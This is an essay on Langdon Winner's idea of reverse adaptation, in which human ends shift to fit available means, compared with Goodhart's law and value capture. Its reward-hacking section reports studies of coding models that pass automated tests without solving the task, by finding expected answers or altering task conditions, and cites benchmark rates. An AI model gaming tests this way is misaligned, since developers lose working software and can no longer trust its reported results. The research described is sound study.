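# Langdon Winner's idea of reverse adaptation and AI systems that optimize proxy goals

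## What did Langdon Winner mean by reverse adaptation?

Reverse adaptation is the adjustment of what people want to the tools, methods and organisations they have for getting it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave it that name in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) because it reverses the order most people take for granted, in which people first choose an end and then find the means to achieve it. The idea bears on artificial intelligence because developers usually train and judge AI systems by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, and people who depend on such systems may come to want whatever the proxy measures. Few writers on AI have used Winner's term, but many discuss a related problem called Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines are rewarded for raising it.

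### The book and its debts

Winner studied political theory at the University of California, Berkeley, and was working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when the book appeared. In the preface he traces the book to the Berkeley of the 1960s, whose leaders thought of the university as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. He got his first glimpse of the subject there in December 1964, when the student activist Mario Savio gave a speech urging a crowd to throw their bodies on the gears of the machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was one of the colleagues who commented on later drafts. Many readers know Winner better for a later essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in the 1980 *Modern Technology* issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

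*Autonomous Technology* studies the recurring belief that technology has slipped out of human control. Winner looks for what is reasonable in the belief and asks readers to make up their own minds about the rest, so his own position is hard to identify. In the chapter on reverse adaptation, he builds a theory from the work of several earlier critics and often presents their views and his own in the same paragraph.

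Of the critics he draws on, Winner relies most on Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian. According to EBSCO, Ellul's *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. The book is about "technique", Ellul's term for every method that people have reasoned out for the sake of efficiency, in any field, with or without machines. Winner calls the book the starting point for his own questions, but also calls it flawed. He complains that Ellul stretches technique to cover everything from skyscrapers to roller skating and argues in a way that lets no example count against him. Winner wanted to keep Ellul's observations but drop the claim that a single force explains them all.

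Merton's influence on the idea is less certain. Mars Hill Audio prints Winner's passage on reverse adaptation beside a closely matching remark by Merton. He says that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how takes on an ultimate value, and ends into means, so that things people once prized for themselves now have to be useful for something else. But Mars Hill made the pairing, and Winner's index has no entry for Merton. Winner did work from the English translation of Ellul, which has a foreword by Merton, so some influence is likely.

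### The tool-use model

Winner first describes the ordinary picture that reverse adaptation inverts. He calls this picture the tool-use idea, and it has four steps. A person starts with an end in mind, chooses an instrument (usually after weighing two or more alternatives), uses it in the established way, and judges the result by the original end. For example, someone who wants to cross a river might compare a boat with a raft, choose the boat, row across, and check that they have reached the right bank.

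Winner thinks this straight line from end to result is the exception in modern life. Technical work now happens inside large, closely connected organisations, where most people take part at only one point and hardly anyone follows a process from conception to result. Consumers join at the last stage, where they enjoy a product without having set the goals of the system that made it, chosen among designs or helped run it. Winner calls this "utilization" to distinguish it from use. In his sense, a household that switches on a lamp is utilising the electricity grid, not using it.

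Other people join in the middle, when the parts of the system, including the human ones, have to work together. Winner places reverse adaptation at this stage and defines it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

Dividing up work can cause people to lose sight of its purpose, because if nobody follows the whole process, nobody is well placed to compare the result with the original end. But division alone does not cause reverse adaptation. A power company can spread its tasks over thousands of employees and still serve its founders' purpose. Winner still has to show that ends do change, and he spends most of his account trying to do so.

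Winner limits his claim, writing that nobody in this tradition has argued that technology is completely detached from human wants. Even Ellul, whom he treats as the extreme case, holds that technique advances only by satisfying social needs, and that people have wants and make decisions at every step. Winner compares the situation to driving, where someone is at the wheel but the relation between car and driver is not always what the tool-use model would lead us to expect.

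### From the workplace to the rest of life

In Winner's account, standards of performance are the first ends to change. Efficiency, meaning the most output for each unit of input, is plainly important on an assembly line, and so is speed. People who spend their working days under such standards then begin to apply them to leisure, learning and conversation. Winner objects to this spread beyond the area where the standards made sense, not to the standards themselves, and complains that people now admire speed for its own sake, no matter what is going faster.

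His example is the fashion for speed reading, which its promoters called "reading dynamics" and which he associates with the teacher Evelyn Wood. The method promised more words per minute together with better comprehension. Slow reading, Winner objects, can be an occasion for thought, and Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and ponder what they had found in a book. By the standard of words per minute the walk is wasted time. (Winner then invites his readers to stop and think of other cases, and warns them that this will hurt their reading speed.)

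Whether anything has gone wrong here depends on what reading was for. An official with forty reports to clear by Friday loses nothing by reading them fast. But reading has several values, and the speed-reading course keeps only one of them. Earlier in the book, Winner makes the general point that when people restate an end in technical terms, a crucial element often disappears and something the technique requires takes its place. To tell this substitution from an improvement, one needs to know the original standard, meaning the end as people understood it before the means changed it.

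Winner finds two mechanisms in the literature that would explain why standards spread in this way. The first is in personality, and he takes it from Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans in the 1960s. Keniston traced only part of their trouble to the identity crises and generation gap that commentators usually blamed. He attributed another part to what he called the technological ego, the side of a person that solves problems, measures and keeps control. He thought American families and schools trained this side so hard that it had come to dominate play, fantasy and feeling, and he described the result as a dictatorship within the personality. Winner comments that a society arranged like this hardly needs policing, because people's own drives and ideas of what is desirable keep them in line.

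The second mechanism requires no change of personality. Winner argues that modern institutions tend to arrange decisions so that only instrumental reasons, meaning reasons about how well something works, affect the outcome. Following Ellul, he explains that when means become very powerful, people assume they already know their ends and concentrate on finding the best technique. They still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but they no longer ask what those ideals require. They spend more of their time comparing methods and gradually stop arguing about ends. The members of an institution can eventually lose the ability to examine its basic commitments.

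The second claim, about decisions, looks stronger than the first. Keniston's technological ego is a psychologist's interpretation of one group of troubled young people, and Winner extends it to everybody. The claim about decisions is easier to check, since anyone can sit in a meeting and listen for which reasons count. It also explains how an institution could change its ends even if most of its members would still name the old ones in private.

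### Wanting a car

Ends also change when they become attached to particular instruments. People have general ends such as health, shelter and mobility. In practice, Winner says, the wish to move about becomes the wish to own a car, the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Each of these depends on a long chain of other equipment and organisations, so anyone who wants one of them also needs the whole chain to be maintained. Winner remarks that he votes for all of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, every time he switches on his typewriter.

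The joke shows only that a writer who switches on a typewriter depends on the power company, and a person can depend on something while wishing for an alternative. Wanting a car in order to get around is also consistent with the tool-use model. The end has changed only if the general wish no longer guides the particular one, for instance if a town keeps widening its roads after it has become clear that people would get around more easily some other way. Winner does not distinguish these cases, and his examples probably include some of each.

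### What a measurement leaves out

Winner's most useful point is about techniques for finding out how well a job is going, such as tests, samples, surveys and statistics, as distinct from the techniques that do the job. Each can register certain things and blocks out the rest. Each also has its own requirements, which people and institutions have to meet if they want a proper evaluation. As a result, they adapt to the part of what matters that the technique can register.

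An anecdote earlier in the chapter shows the first step on its own. An opinion researcher asked Winner about his attitudes to the gas company, and Winner said he was not sure he had any. The researcher took out a printed form and asked whether, and how strongly, he agreed that the company's employees were prompt and courteous. As Winner worked through the questions, he found himself producing attitudes on the spot. The form had no place for the one strong opinion he did hold, that public utilities in the United States should not be in private hands. He assumed the company would add his answers to thousands of others and treat the total as the view of the public.

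For the second step Winner turns to the College Entrance Examination Board, which sets entrance tests for many American colleges. A computer scored the tests, so they could measure only what a student could express by pencilling in squares on a sheet during a four-hour examination. Students and teachers soon learned what was at stake, and Winner says it was not unusual for pupils in their last year of high school to spend most of their time practising what the tests were likely to require. By the mid-1970s there was "genuine concern" that basic writing skills were deteriorating fast, simply because multiple-choice examinations did not measure them. Winner quotes a Board official, identified in his notes as its vice-president Albert G. Sims, who spoke to the *New York Times* in January 1976. Sims said teachers were telling the Board that if its basic tests did not require writing, schools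 would not value it and teachers would not ask for it. Winner concludes that techniques of measurement become "purely self-fulfilling", because whatever a test leaves out loses its importance and the test then seems to cover everything important.

The Board set long written examinations from 1900, then replaced them with short-answer tests after 41 years because examiners could not agree on the marks. Time reported that the same geometry paper had received 33 from one examiner and 67 from another. Machine scoring was fairer because it gave the same answer sheet the same mark every time, but the new tests measured less than the written examinations had.

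Colleges noticed the loss. In the 1970s Bowdoin College led several colleges, including Harvard, in proposing that the Board bring a writing sample back into its tests. According to The Harvard Crimson, the proposal failed because of its cost. Winner does not mention the episode, but it fits his second mechanism well, because a financial reason outweighed an educational one. The Board did devise a new test of written English to help colleges place their first-year students. It had 50 questions, and about 425,000 high-school students took it the first time it was offered, according to a Time article about students who arrived at Berkeley with good grades in English but could not write to the university's standard.

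In this example, Winner reports a worry about writing but doesn't measure any decline, and the word "simply" is too strong for his claim about the cause. In The Harvard Crimson's report, a Bowdoin official blamed high schools for offering inessential electives at the expense of basic language skills. Time's article on Berkeley also quoted a complaint that verbal scores on the Board's own tests were falling across the country. If schools had merely traded essays for test practice, the skills tested should have held up. The tests may well have pushed writing out of some classrooms, but there were probably other causes too.

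It is also unclear whose ends had changed. The teachers Sims described knew that writing mattered, or they would not have complained. They had changed what they taught, or expected to change it, but their own standard stayed the same. Reverse adaptation in the full sense requires someone to stop caring about writing. The most likely candidates are pupils who had never met any other idea of what English lessons were for, and Winner doesn't discuss them.

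Later events support his view that tests are powerful more than they support his gloom about that power. In 1988 a panel reviewing the SAT, the Board's main admissions test, thought that adding a writing test would send schools a very strong message about the importance of writing, as Education Week (1988) reported, and several educators expected high schools to respond. The essay was introduced in March 2005 and lasted 25 minutes. Les Perelman, a critic who had studied more than 50 sample essays, told Education Week (2005) that students had no time to plan or revise, although revision is the main thing that separates professional writers from novices. The new essay therefore did not restore the original standard, but gave schools a reason to teach a kind of writing that fits into 25 minutes. In 2014 the Board announced that the essay would become optional. Faculty representatives at the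 University of California, which had campaigned for a writing section, protested that writing was critical to success there, as the Daily Bruin (2014) reported. Through some forty years of changing tests, there were always people who pointed out what the tests were supposed to be about.

This is hard to reconcile with the bleakest part of the account, which Winner again takes from Ellul. Ellul thinks choice becomes automatic once people have accepted technique everywhere, fitted their ends to it, and come to judge the results by measurements that fit it too. People then merely record which method gives the best result, which a machine could do equally well. Winner calls the argument unsettling and largely accepts it. He says that by this stage only an extraordinary act of will could reopen the question of what is worth doing. The professors in California reopened it without such an effort,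 although they did not get their way.

Winner ends the chapter by claiming only that economics may not be decisive. He grants that market forces also shape technology, and cites the economist Jacob Schmookler on how they influence what people invent. In the next chapter he applies the term to whole industries and public agencies that end up shaping the goals they were set up to serve.

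## How can a technical system come to shape the goals it is meant to serve?

Winner argues that large organisations try to control whatever they depend on, including the goals other people set for them. His argument concerns large technical systems, which he also calls megatechnical systems. These are networks of people, machines and organisations, such as an electricity grid or a defence industry. He grants that people build every such system for a purpose, and asks what can happen to that purpose once the system has grown.

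### From size to control

In a large system each part relies on the others, and the whole relies on other systems for fuel, materials, transport and customers. A car maker can lose weeks of production if its steel does not arrive. Managers face constant uncertainty when they depend on something they cannot control, so they try to bring it inside the organisation or at least make it predictable. Winner calls this planning, meaning foresight combined with control, and he thinks large systems need it in practice. A project that ties up a lot of money and labour for years will fail if its managers cannot count on supplies and sales.

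But managers do not control an independent goal either. The original purpose may block growth, for example if the job is over or the public wants less of the product. And if voters, legislators or customers can set new goals whenever they like, they are as disruptive as an unreliable supplier. Winner concludes that managers have the same reason to control goals as to control supplies, and that goals then become an "input" to the plan like any other. This is irrational if reason means fitting means to ends, but entirely rational if it means arranging the parts of a system so that they work well together.

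This reasoning shows why managers would want to control their goals, but not that they can. An agency that depends on Congress for its money may want a new mission and not get one. Winner presents five patterns of behaviour as evidence that organisations often succeed.

### Five patterns

The first is control of markets. In economic theory, customers decide what companies make by buying or refusing to buy. Winner draws on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith to explain how companies escape this control. A company can buy its suppliers or sales outlets, replacing bargaining with transfers between departments. It can grow so large that smaller firms have to accept its prices. Or it can sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance, preferably with the state. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel, but Winner omits the details because he considers the matter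 "part of modern folklore".

Organisations also gain influence over the governments that should regulate them. Winner mentions railways, oil companies and public utilities, and says that the Food and Drug Administration regularly let companies put untested additives into mass-produced food. But he thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which could more or less write their own instructions.

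An organisation that has finished its job may look for another. NASA, the American space agency, landed people on the moon in 1969 and then had to justify keeping its engineers and equipment together. Winner lists the projects it proposed, including the space shuttle, flights to Mars and a new short-take-off aircraft, and says the basic argument was always that the aerospace "team" should stay together. He jokes that the agency, which had wanted money in the early 1960s to send astronauts into the unknown, now wanted it to fly businessmen from Daly City to Lake Tahoe. He finds the same reasoning in military aviation. Even if the country has no need for a new bomber, the manufacturers need the contract and cities such as Seattle need the manufacturers, and those needs become the reason to build it.

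Companies can also use advertising, product design and promotion to create the needs they serve. Winner's examples are automatic garage door openers, extra-dry deodorant and a type of car suspension.

The remaining pattern is the discovery of a crisis, which can be a threat or a shortage. Winner says the Department of Defense always had several threats in preparation, so that if Congress lost interest in new weapons, the latest intelligence could show that a "gap" had opened between the United States and its enemy. This works best when the armed forces of two continents can each point to what the other is doing. Outsiders find it hard to judge a shortage because the organisation that announces it may hold nearly all the information about it. The shortage may be real, but they are in no position to ask what caused it or what the alternatives are, so they agree to the expansion the organisation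 recommends.

Power companies combined two of these patterns. According to Winner, they spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public about the energy crisis. He suggests calling this "double reverse adaptation."

Winner presents all five patterns as reverse adaptation, but only some fit his definition, which requires human ends to change. A company that buys its suppliers or gets a regulation softened may still have the goal it started with. Officials who exaggerate an enemy's strength change what the public believes safety requires, but not its wish to be safe. NASA's search for a mission fits much better, because the means came first and people looked for an end to suit them. Advertising fits if it changes what customers want rather than just informing them. Winner also treats most of his examples as common knowledge and gives each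 a few sentences, so they illustrate the theory more than they support it.

### Technocracy without technocrats

This argument leads Winner to redefine technocracy, which usually means rule by technical experts. Researchers who tested for it looked for a small group of engineers or planners at the centre of power, with mixed findings. Winner thinks they were looking for the wrong thing. He defines technocracy as a condition in which reverse adaptation and the technological imperative both appear to a whole society as overwhelming necessities. The technological imperative is his term for the operating requirements a society has to meet to keep its large systems working. For example, a country that relies on electricity must provide the grid with fuel, money and helpful laws, which Winner describes as providing means for the means.

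On this view, it hardly matters who makes the decisions or whether they have technical training. A senator who knows no engineering can see that closing an aircraft factory would cost jobs, and so can the voters. They regard supporting the system as ordinary political realism. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* points out that Winner asked "What governs?" instead of the usual "Who governs?"

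Here Winner disagrees with Ellul, who expected every technical system to end up under a central state run by an elite. Winner thinks organisations strong enough to control their surroundings would also be strong enough to resist control from above. They would ask the state for money and protection but keep managing their own affairs. He therefore expects power to lie with many separate industries and agencies, which tell the state what they need.

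### Who is doing the wanting?

Winner writes of systems that fear extinction, seek missions and decide to take political action. By a system he means a large collection of people and machines, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking", and he attributes the behaviour to the whole. He uses this definition to answer the objection that equipment such as an electricity grid can't do these things, and that only the executives, officials and engineers can, who have jobs, budgets and reputations to protect.

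This is a reasonable way to talk, much as one might say that a market panicked. NASA can outlive its purpose without anyone there deciding that it should. Engineers propose projects in their own line of work, managers back whatever keeps their departments open, and members of Congress vote for jobs in their districts. Together they produce an agency in search of a mission. But this explanation depends on what those people wanted, which Winner seldom examines. His writing also makes it hard to see who could have chosen differently. In *Techne and Politeia Revisited*, the philosopher Larry Hickman (1996) finds a similar gap in Winner's later proposal that societies should choose technologies to suit their political ends, and asks who gets to do the choosing.

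### Profit, class and the people in charge

Profit is a simpler explanation for several of the cases. A power company earns more if it sells more electricity, and it may also earn more if fear of a shortage persuades the public to pay for new plants. Marxists would add that what Winner calls the requirements of the system are really the interests of the ruling class. Winner grants that market forces shape technology, and he offers his theory as a supplement to explanations based on interests or class. He thinks anybody who took charge of a large technical system would have to do roughly the same things to maintain it, whatever their class or beliefs.

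Winner's main example is Lenin, who wrote just before the October Revolution of 1917 of a future in which the whole population would take part in governing. Once in power, Lenin called for the electrification of the entire country, and for Soviet Russia to adopt the Taylor system, a capitalist method of analysing and controlling workers' movements that he considered partly brutal. Production came first, and the higher aims of the revolution had to wait. Private profit doesn't explain this. But the new government also had enemies to fight and an economy to rescue, as Winner acknowledges, so technology was not the only pressure on it. Lenin had also already agreed with Engels before the revolution that factories, railways and ships cannot run without subordination, so he did not come to that view by having to run them.

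The Chinese coal city of Fushun provides a better test. 4TU.Ethics' *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) describes research by Victor Seow on the imperial Japanese, Chinese Nationalist and Chinese Communist governments that controlled the city at different times. The three regimes were very different, but all wanted heavy industry, cheap energy and labour-saving machinery, and all tied economic growth to producing and burning more coal. This is what we would expect from Winner's theory, but it is not conclusive, because all three also wanted national self-sufficiency, which would have given them a reason to mine coal anyway.

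The two explanations lead to different predictions about a technology that loses money. Owners who care only about profit should abandon it, whereas on Winner's account people will often keep supporting it because so much else depends on it. Public agencies also help distinguish the two explanations because they have no profits to protect, although their officials do have budgets to protect.

### Needs that somebody else needed

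One objection to the claim that industry creates needs is that people have always wanted the kinds of thing their society could supply; nobody needed a telephone before there were telephones. Winner calls this "undoubtedly correct", but says that companies now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did in earlier periods. He also refuses to call the resulting needs false, since people who say they must have an automatic garage door opener really do want one. He criticises these needs for not being autonomous, because they exist largely to suit the organisations that supply the goods.

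That does not seem to be enough. Every want has causes outside the person who has it, and someone who loves the violin because her parents were set on having a musician in the family does not love it any less genuinely. Showing that the persuasion was deliberate does not settle the matter either, since public health campaigns are deliberate too. A more useful test would be whether people would keep the want if they knew where it came from and had a fair look at the alternatives. Many owners of garage door openers probably would. People are less likely to keep the want in cases like Winner's shortages, where the organisation that benefits from it also controls most of what they know about the alternatives.

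### Learning what the means can do

Changing an end to suit the means can be reasonable, although much of the argument so far may seem to assume that people ought to keep the ends they started with. The American philosopher John Dewey thought it irrational to fix an end before looking into the means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains, he held that people cannot judge what an end is worth until they know what reaching it will require and what will follow. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She reasonably decides that the lake is not so attractive after all.

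Hickman, who draws on Dewey, treats this kind of adjustment as a normal part of inquiry, in which people constantly fit their ends and the available means to each other. He classes Winner as a pessimist about technology, although he calls the pessimism "piecemeal" and admits it is witty.

Winner is closer to Dewey than this suggests. He says he is not arguing that reverse adaptation is "inherently wrong", only that it does not match the tool-use model, so people who rely on that model will not get what they expect. But he doesn't stay neutral. Some pages later he writes that technological politics tends to erode the integrity of the processes through which a society decides its direction, and the joke about Lake Tahoe was hardly neutral either.

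The walker's case differs from NASA's in who revises the end and what they know. She lives with the consequences of going on or turning back, can see the log and the bear for herself, and remembers that she wanted to reach the lake. When an agency proposes its own next mission, the people who stand to gain from the new goal help to choose it and supply much of the evidence for it, while taxpayers pay for it. The new goal may still be a good one. To find out, the public has to remember what the agency was for and ask whether it would set up an agency to pursue the new goal if none existed. People may then decide that the old end no longer matters. Dewey's argument supports their right to do so, but it does not cover a case in which they gave up the old end without noticing or had no real chance to refuse.

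### Is this technological determinism?

Winner makes fairly modest claims about how often this happens. He thinks organisations influence their regulators often enough for it to count as normal, but he says the five patterns are not universal and that people still sometimes choose an end first and then the means. He hypothesises that reverse adaptation becomes more important as large systems come to dominate more of social life. He suggests a test, working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending reflects each model, but declines to carry it out. The test would be difficult because somebody would have to decide how to count cases like a contract for a new bomber, which might meet a real military need and also keep a factory open.

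Even so, Winner has a reputation as a technological determinist, someone who thinks technology drives social change. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, notes that Merritt Roe Smith named Winner, Ellul and the critic Lewis Mumford as the three key determinist thinkers. Swer distinguishes a strict sense of determinism, which Bruce Bimber defends, in which the state of technology and the laws of nature together permit only one future course of social change. In the looser sense, technology shapes and limits what happens in a society. Swer thinks hardly anyone has ever held the strict view. Winner does not, since he allows exceptions, but the looser sense fits him well. He comes closest to the strict view when he says that the pressures on whoever is in charge are "perhaps even insurmountable".

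A few years later Winner, in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, rejected what he called naive technological determinism. As 4TU.Ethics explains, the essay distinguishes technologies that require a certain kind of politics from those that are merely compatible with it. The atomic bomb needs a central chain of command, while solar power may suit a democracy but does not require or guarantee one. The history of coal supports the weaker claim of compatibility. Timothy Mitchell has argued that coal miners, railwaymen and dockers in Europe and North America could bring their national economies to a halt, and that they used this power to win the vote for working men and the eight-hour day. In Fushun, coal served three governments that were far from democratic.

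In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (2026, in Fox and Cressman's *Arrangements of Power*), Longo and Coeckelbergh criticize philosophers for reading Winner's 1980 essay in isolation and therefore concentrating on the direct effects of particular objects, such as the low bridges near New York that let cars through but not buses. In Winner's other writings, they find that he was also interested in how technologies shape the conditions that make political life possible. They apply this idea to social media algorithms, which constantly readjust and so have no settled form as a bridge does. Reverse adaptation belongs to the part of Winner's work they want to recover, since it concerns how whole systems develop over time.

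Other scholars doubt that there are any technological imperatives. *Critical Constructivism* argues that alternative designs and choices exist, so nobody can deduce a society's future from its technology. *Pragmatism and Critical Theory of Technology* adds that people in technological societies are far from powerless and that technical life is too chaotic to fit a dystopia. Winner can accept that there are alternatives while people are still designing a system, because his argument applies mainly after thousands of jobs and many other services have come to depend on the design they chose.

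The philosopher Alfred Nordmann reads *Autonomous Technology* in this way in *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), a response to Winner's lecture for the 2020 Bernal Prize. People argue about whether to accept or ban a new technology, Nordmann writes, but they take the existing world of cars, power plants and antibiotics as given. To help students question this dependence, Winner has asked them to give up a technology they rely on for one week and write down what happens, so that they can notice what they want without it. A person can do this with a telephone, but a country cannot switch off its electricity grid for a week to find out what its people want it for.

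## How does reverse adaptation differ from Goodhart's law and reward hacking?

In Goodhart's law and reward hacking, the goal stays the same and the measure drifts away from it, whereas in reverse adaptation the goal moves towards the measure. This makes reverse adaptation harder to notice, because people usually spot a bad measure by comparing the results with what they wanted, and that comparison no longer helps once they have come to want whatever the measure records. Winner's idea also covers cases that involve no measure, such as NASA's search for a new mission, but his account of the College Board's tests comes very close to the other two ideas.

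### Goodhart's law

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives familiar examples of proxies, such as measuring test scores when people care about education, or GDP when they care about welfare. Such measures leave something out, but this does little harm as long as nobody has much reason to raise them.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly thought that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever they were using it to monitor.

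*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the regressional variant, high scores partly reflect luck, so the top scorers tend to be worse than their scores suggest. In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may give false readings in a storm stronger than it was built for. In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes, as in the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British were paying for dead ones.

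The bounty in the cobra story changed what people wanted by giving them a new reason to collect snakes, but the officials still wanted fewer cobras, and by that standard their scheme failed. Manheim and Garrabrant define all four variants by the goal that the person using the proxy intends, and they do not consider what happens if that goal changes too.

The same pattern may extend beyond economics and schools. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) look for it in neuroscience and ecology, and call it proxy failure. They argue that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They add that the failure is often only partial. For example, scores on a test that teachers have taught to may still partly reflect what pupils know.

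### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high training or test score in a way its designers did not want. Researchers often study it in programming, where automatic tests check whether code works. A model can sometimes pass these tests without solving the problem, by finding the expected answers or changing the conditions of the task.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight models 20 programming tasks, with three attempts at each, and looked for behaviour that suggests cheating. At least one model showed such behaviour on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to show it on harder tasks. A single attempt by one model was enough for a task to count, so the result does not mean that the models usually cheated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that could use software tools. The share of attempts that exploited a loophole ranged from zero for Claude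 Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

These counts depend on knowing the purpose of each task. In one of the 18 tasks, every model searched the system's files, which elsewhere might have meant that it was looking for the answers. But the task was to repair a fault in how the system built its software, so reading the configuration was part of the job, and the researchers thought ordinary engineering was the better explanation. Vague instructions add to the difficulty, since *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones.

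Researchers can avoid some of this doubt by setting impossible tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, whose makers altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, they changed one expected answer or added a requirement that contradicted another. Any model that passes must have cheated. This works because the researchers still have the original specification to compare the result with.

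A reward hack does not change the designers' goal. If a model passes the tests without producing working software, the designers still want working software and can try to write better tests. It would become reverse adaptation if they decided that they had only ever wanted the tests to pass.

### A school with ten hours

An example made up for this report shows the difference in numbers. Suppose a school divides 10 hours a week between test skills (*t* hours) and writing (*w* hours). Its original standard for a good week is √*t* + √*w*, so the first hour spent on either subject does more good than the tenth. The official test measures only √*t*.

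If the school spends 5 hours on each, its test score is 2.24 and the value of the week is 4.47, the most it can get from 10 hours. If it spends all 10 hours on test skills, the score rises by about 41%, to 3.16, while the value it stood for falls by about 29%, also to 3.16. This is Goodhart's law, and anyone who remembers the original standard can work out that the week is now worth less.

Suppose the timetable stays the same, but people gradually stop caring about writing. Their standard becomes √*t* + *a*√*w*, where *a*, the weight they give to writing, falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.

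| Weight on writing | Best division of hours (test skills / writing) | Best possible value | Value of the actual timetable (10 / 0) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 8 / 2 | 3.54 | 3.16 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |

(The shortfalls are calculated from unrounded figures.) The shortfall disappears under the current standard, even though the lessons have not changed, but it is still 1.31 under the original standard.

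The change can look like a success even if people still care somewhat about writing. If they gave writing a weight of 0.5, the old timetable would be worth 3.35, and they would see that the school had been better off with it. Below a weight of about 0.41, the new timetable is worth more, so parents and teachers could sincerely call the change an improvement while still wishing for a little more writing.

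This does not prove that the lower weight is a mistake. If pupils had come to have less use for writing, the school would be right to spend less time on it, and Dewey would say that people may learn this by trying. The arithmetic also does not explain why anyone's standard would drift towards the test.

### Value capture

*Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), gives the closest modern account of how this happens to a person. Nguyen describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends who both wore Fitbits. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

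He calls this value capture. It happens when a person or group adopts a simplified, usually numerical, version of a value from outside and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. He doesn't object to every use of a proxy. Someone might count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they don't. That person is still using their fuller idea of health to judge whether counting steps is useful.

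His main example, which he uses to distinguish value capture from ordinary bad incentives, comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They studied what happened after *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. Before that, schools had different missions, such as academic research or serving a local community, and applicants had to think about which suited them. Afterwards, a school that pursued an unusual mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Administrators therefore had to chase the ranking even if their own values stayed the same. Most applicants, though, seemed to care about the ranking itself and assumed they ought to get into the "best" school on the list.

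The administrators' position fits Goodhart's law, while the applicants' fits reverse adaptation much better. Nguyen does not put it in those terms, but the Financial Times article *The tyranny of targets* makes a similar contrast between Nguyen and Goodhart. People who change their behaviour to hit a target usually know they are doing it, whereas Nguyen is worried about people who no longer notice.

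It can be hard to tell which has happened. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say she cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each of her articles by its citation count. He calls this "application capture" because the metric has changed how she applies her values but not how she describes them. Asking people what they value would miss this, so it would be more revealing to ask whether they ever check the metric against anything else, as the teachers who complained to the College Board evidently did.

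Nguyen thinks whole governments can be captured too. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind it issued a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. This counts against the idea that people respond only to incentives. But prestige is a kind of reward, and a minister may want a better rank for the headlines without believing that it measures a good life.

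Nguyen attributes the appeal of metrics partly to the needs of large institutions. Administrators have to compare cases from many places and pass information to people who know little about those cases, so they prefer numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, even though these lose a lot of detail. Individuals then find the numbers appealing because they are clear, are easy to justify to others, and relieve them of having to work out what matters. This resembles Winner's argument that techniques of measurement have their own requirements, to which people adapt. But Nguyen's explanation does not require organisations to be self-interested, as they are in Winner's account, since a well-meaning charity would need such numbers just as much.

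Value capture overlaps with reverse adaptation but is not the same. Value capture requires a ready-made statement of a value, so it leaves out a country that comes to want a bomber because it has a bomber factory. It also includes people who had not yet worked out their own values, such as an 18-year-old who adopts a law school ranking before she has thought about what she wants from a legal education. She has no original standard to lose, so one can only compare the ranking with what earlier applicants cared about, or with what she might have come to value herself.

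### What is wrong with being captured?

Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always bad. People often buy a Fitbit because they hope it will change what they care about. But he argues that values work best when they fit a particular life, and that people find this fit by trying out a value and noticing how it goes. As a rock climber, he was miserable while trying to climb harder and harder grades, and much happier once he started looking for elegant routes. A person cannot adjust a step counter or a national ranking in this way.

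Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks it is unclear what. Every proxy distorts the value it stands for, and people use proxies anyway because the value itself is too complicated to measure. He therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad results overall, using a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, true utility (how good things really are) depends on many features of the world, the proxy leaves some of them out, and resources are limited. Any resources spent on an omitted feature could instead go to one the proxy includes, so maximising the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, which in the school example means no hours for writing.

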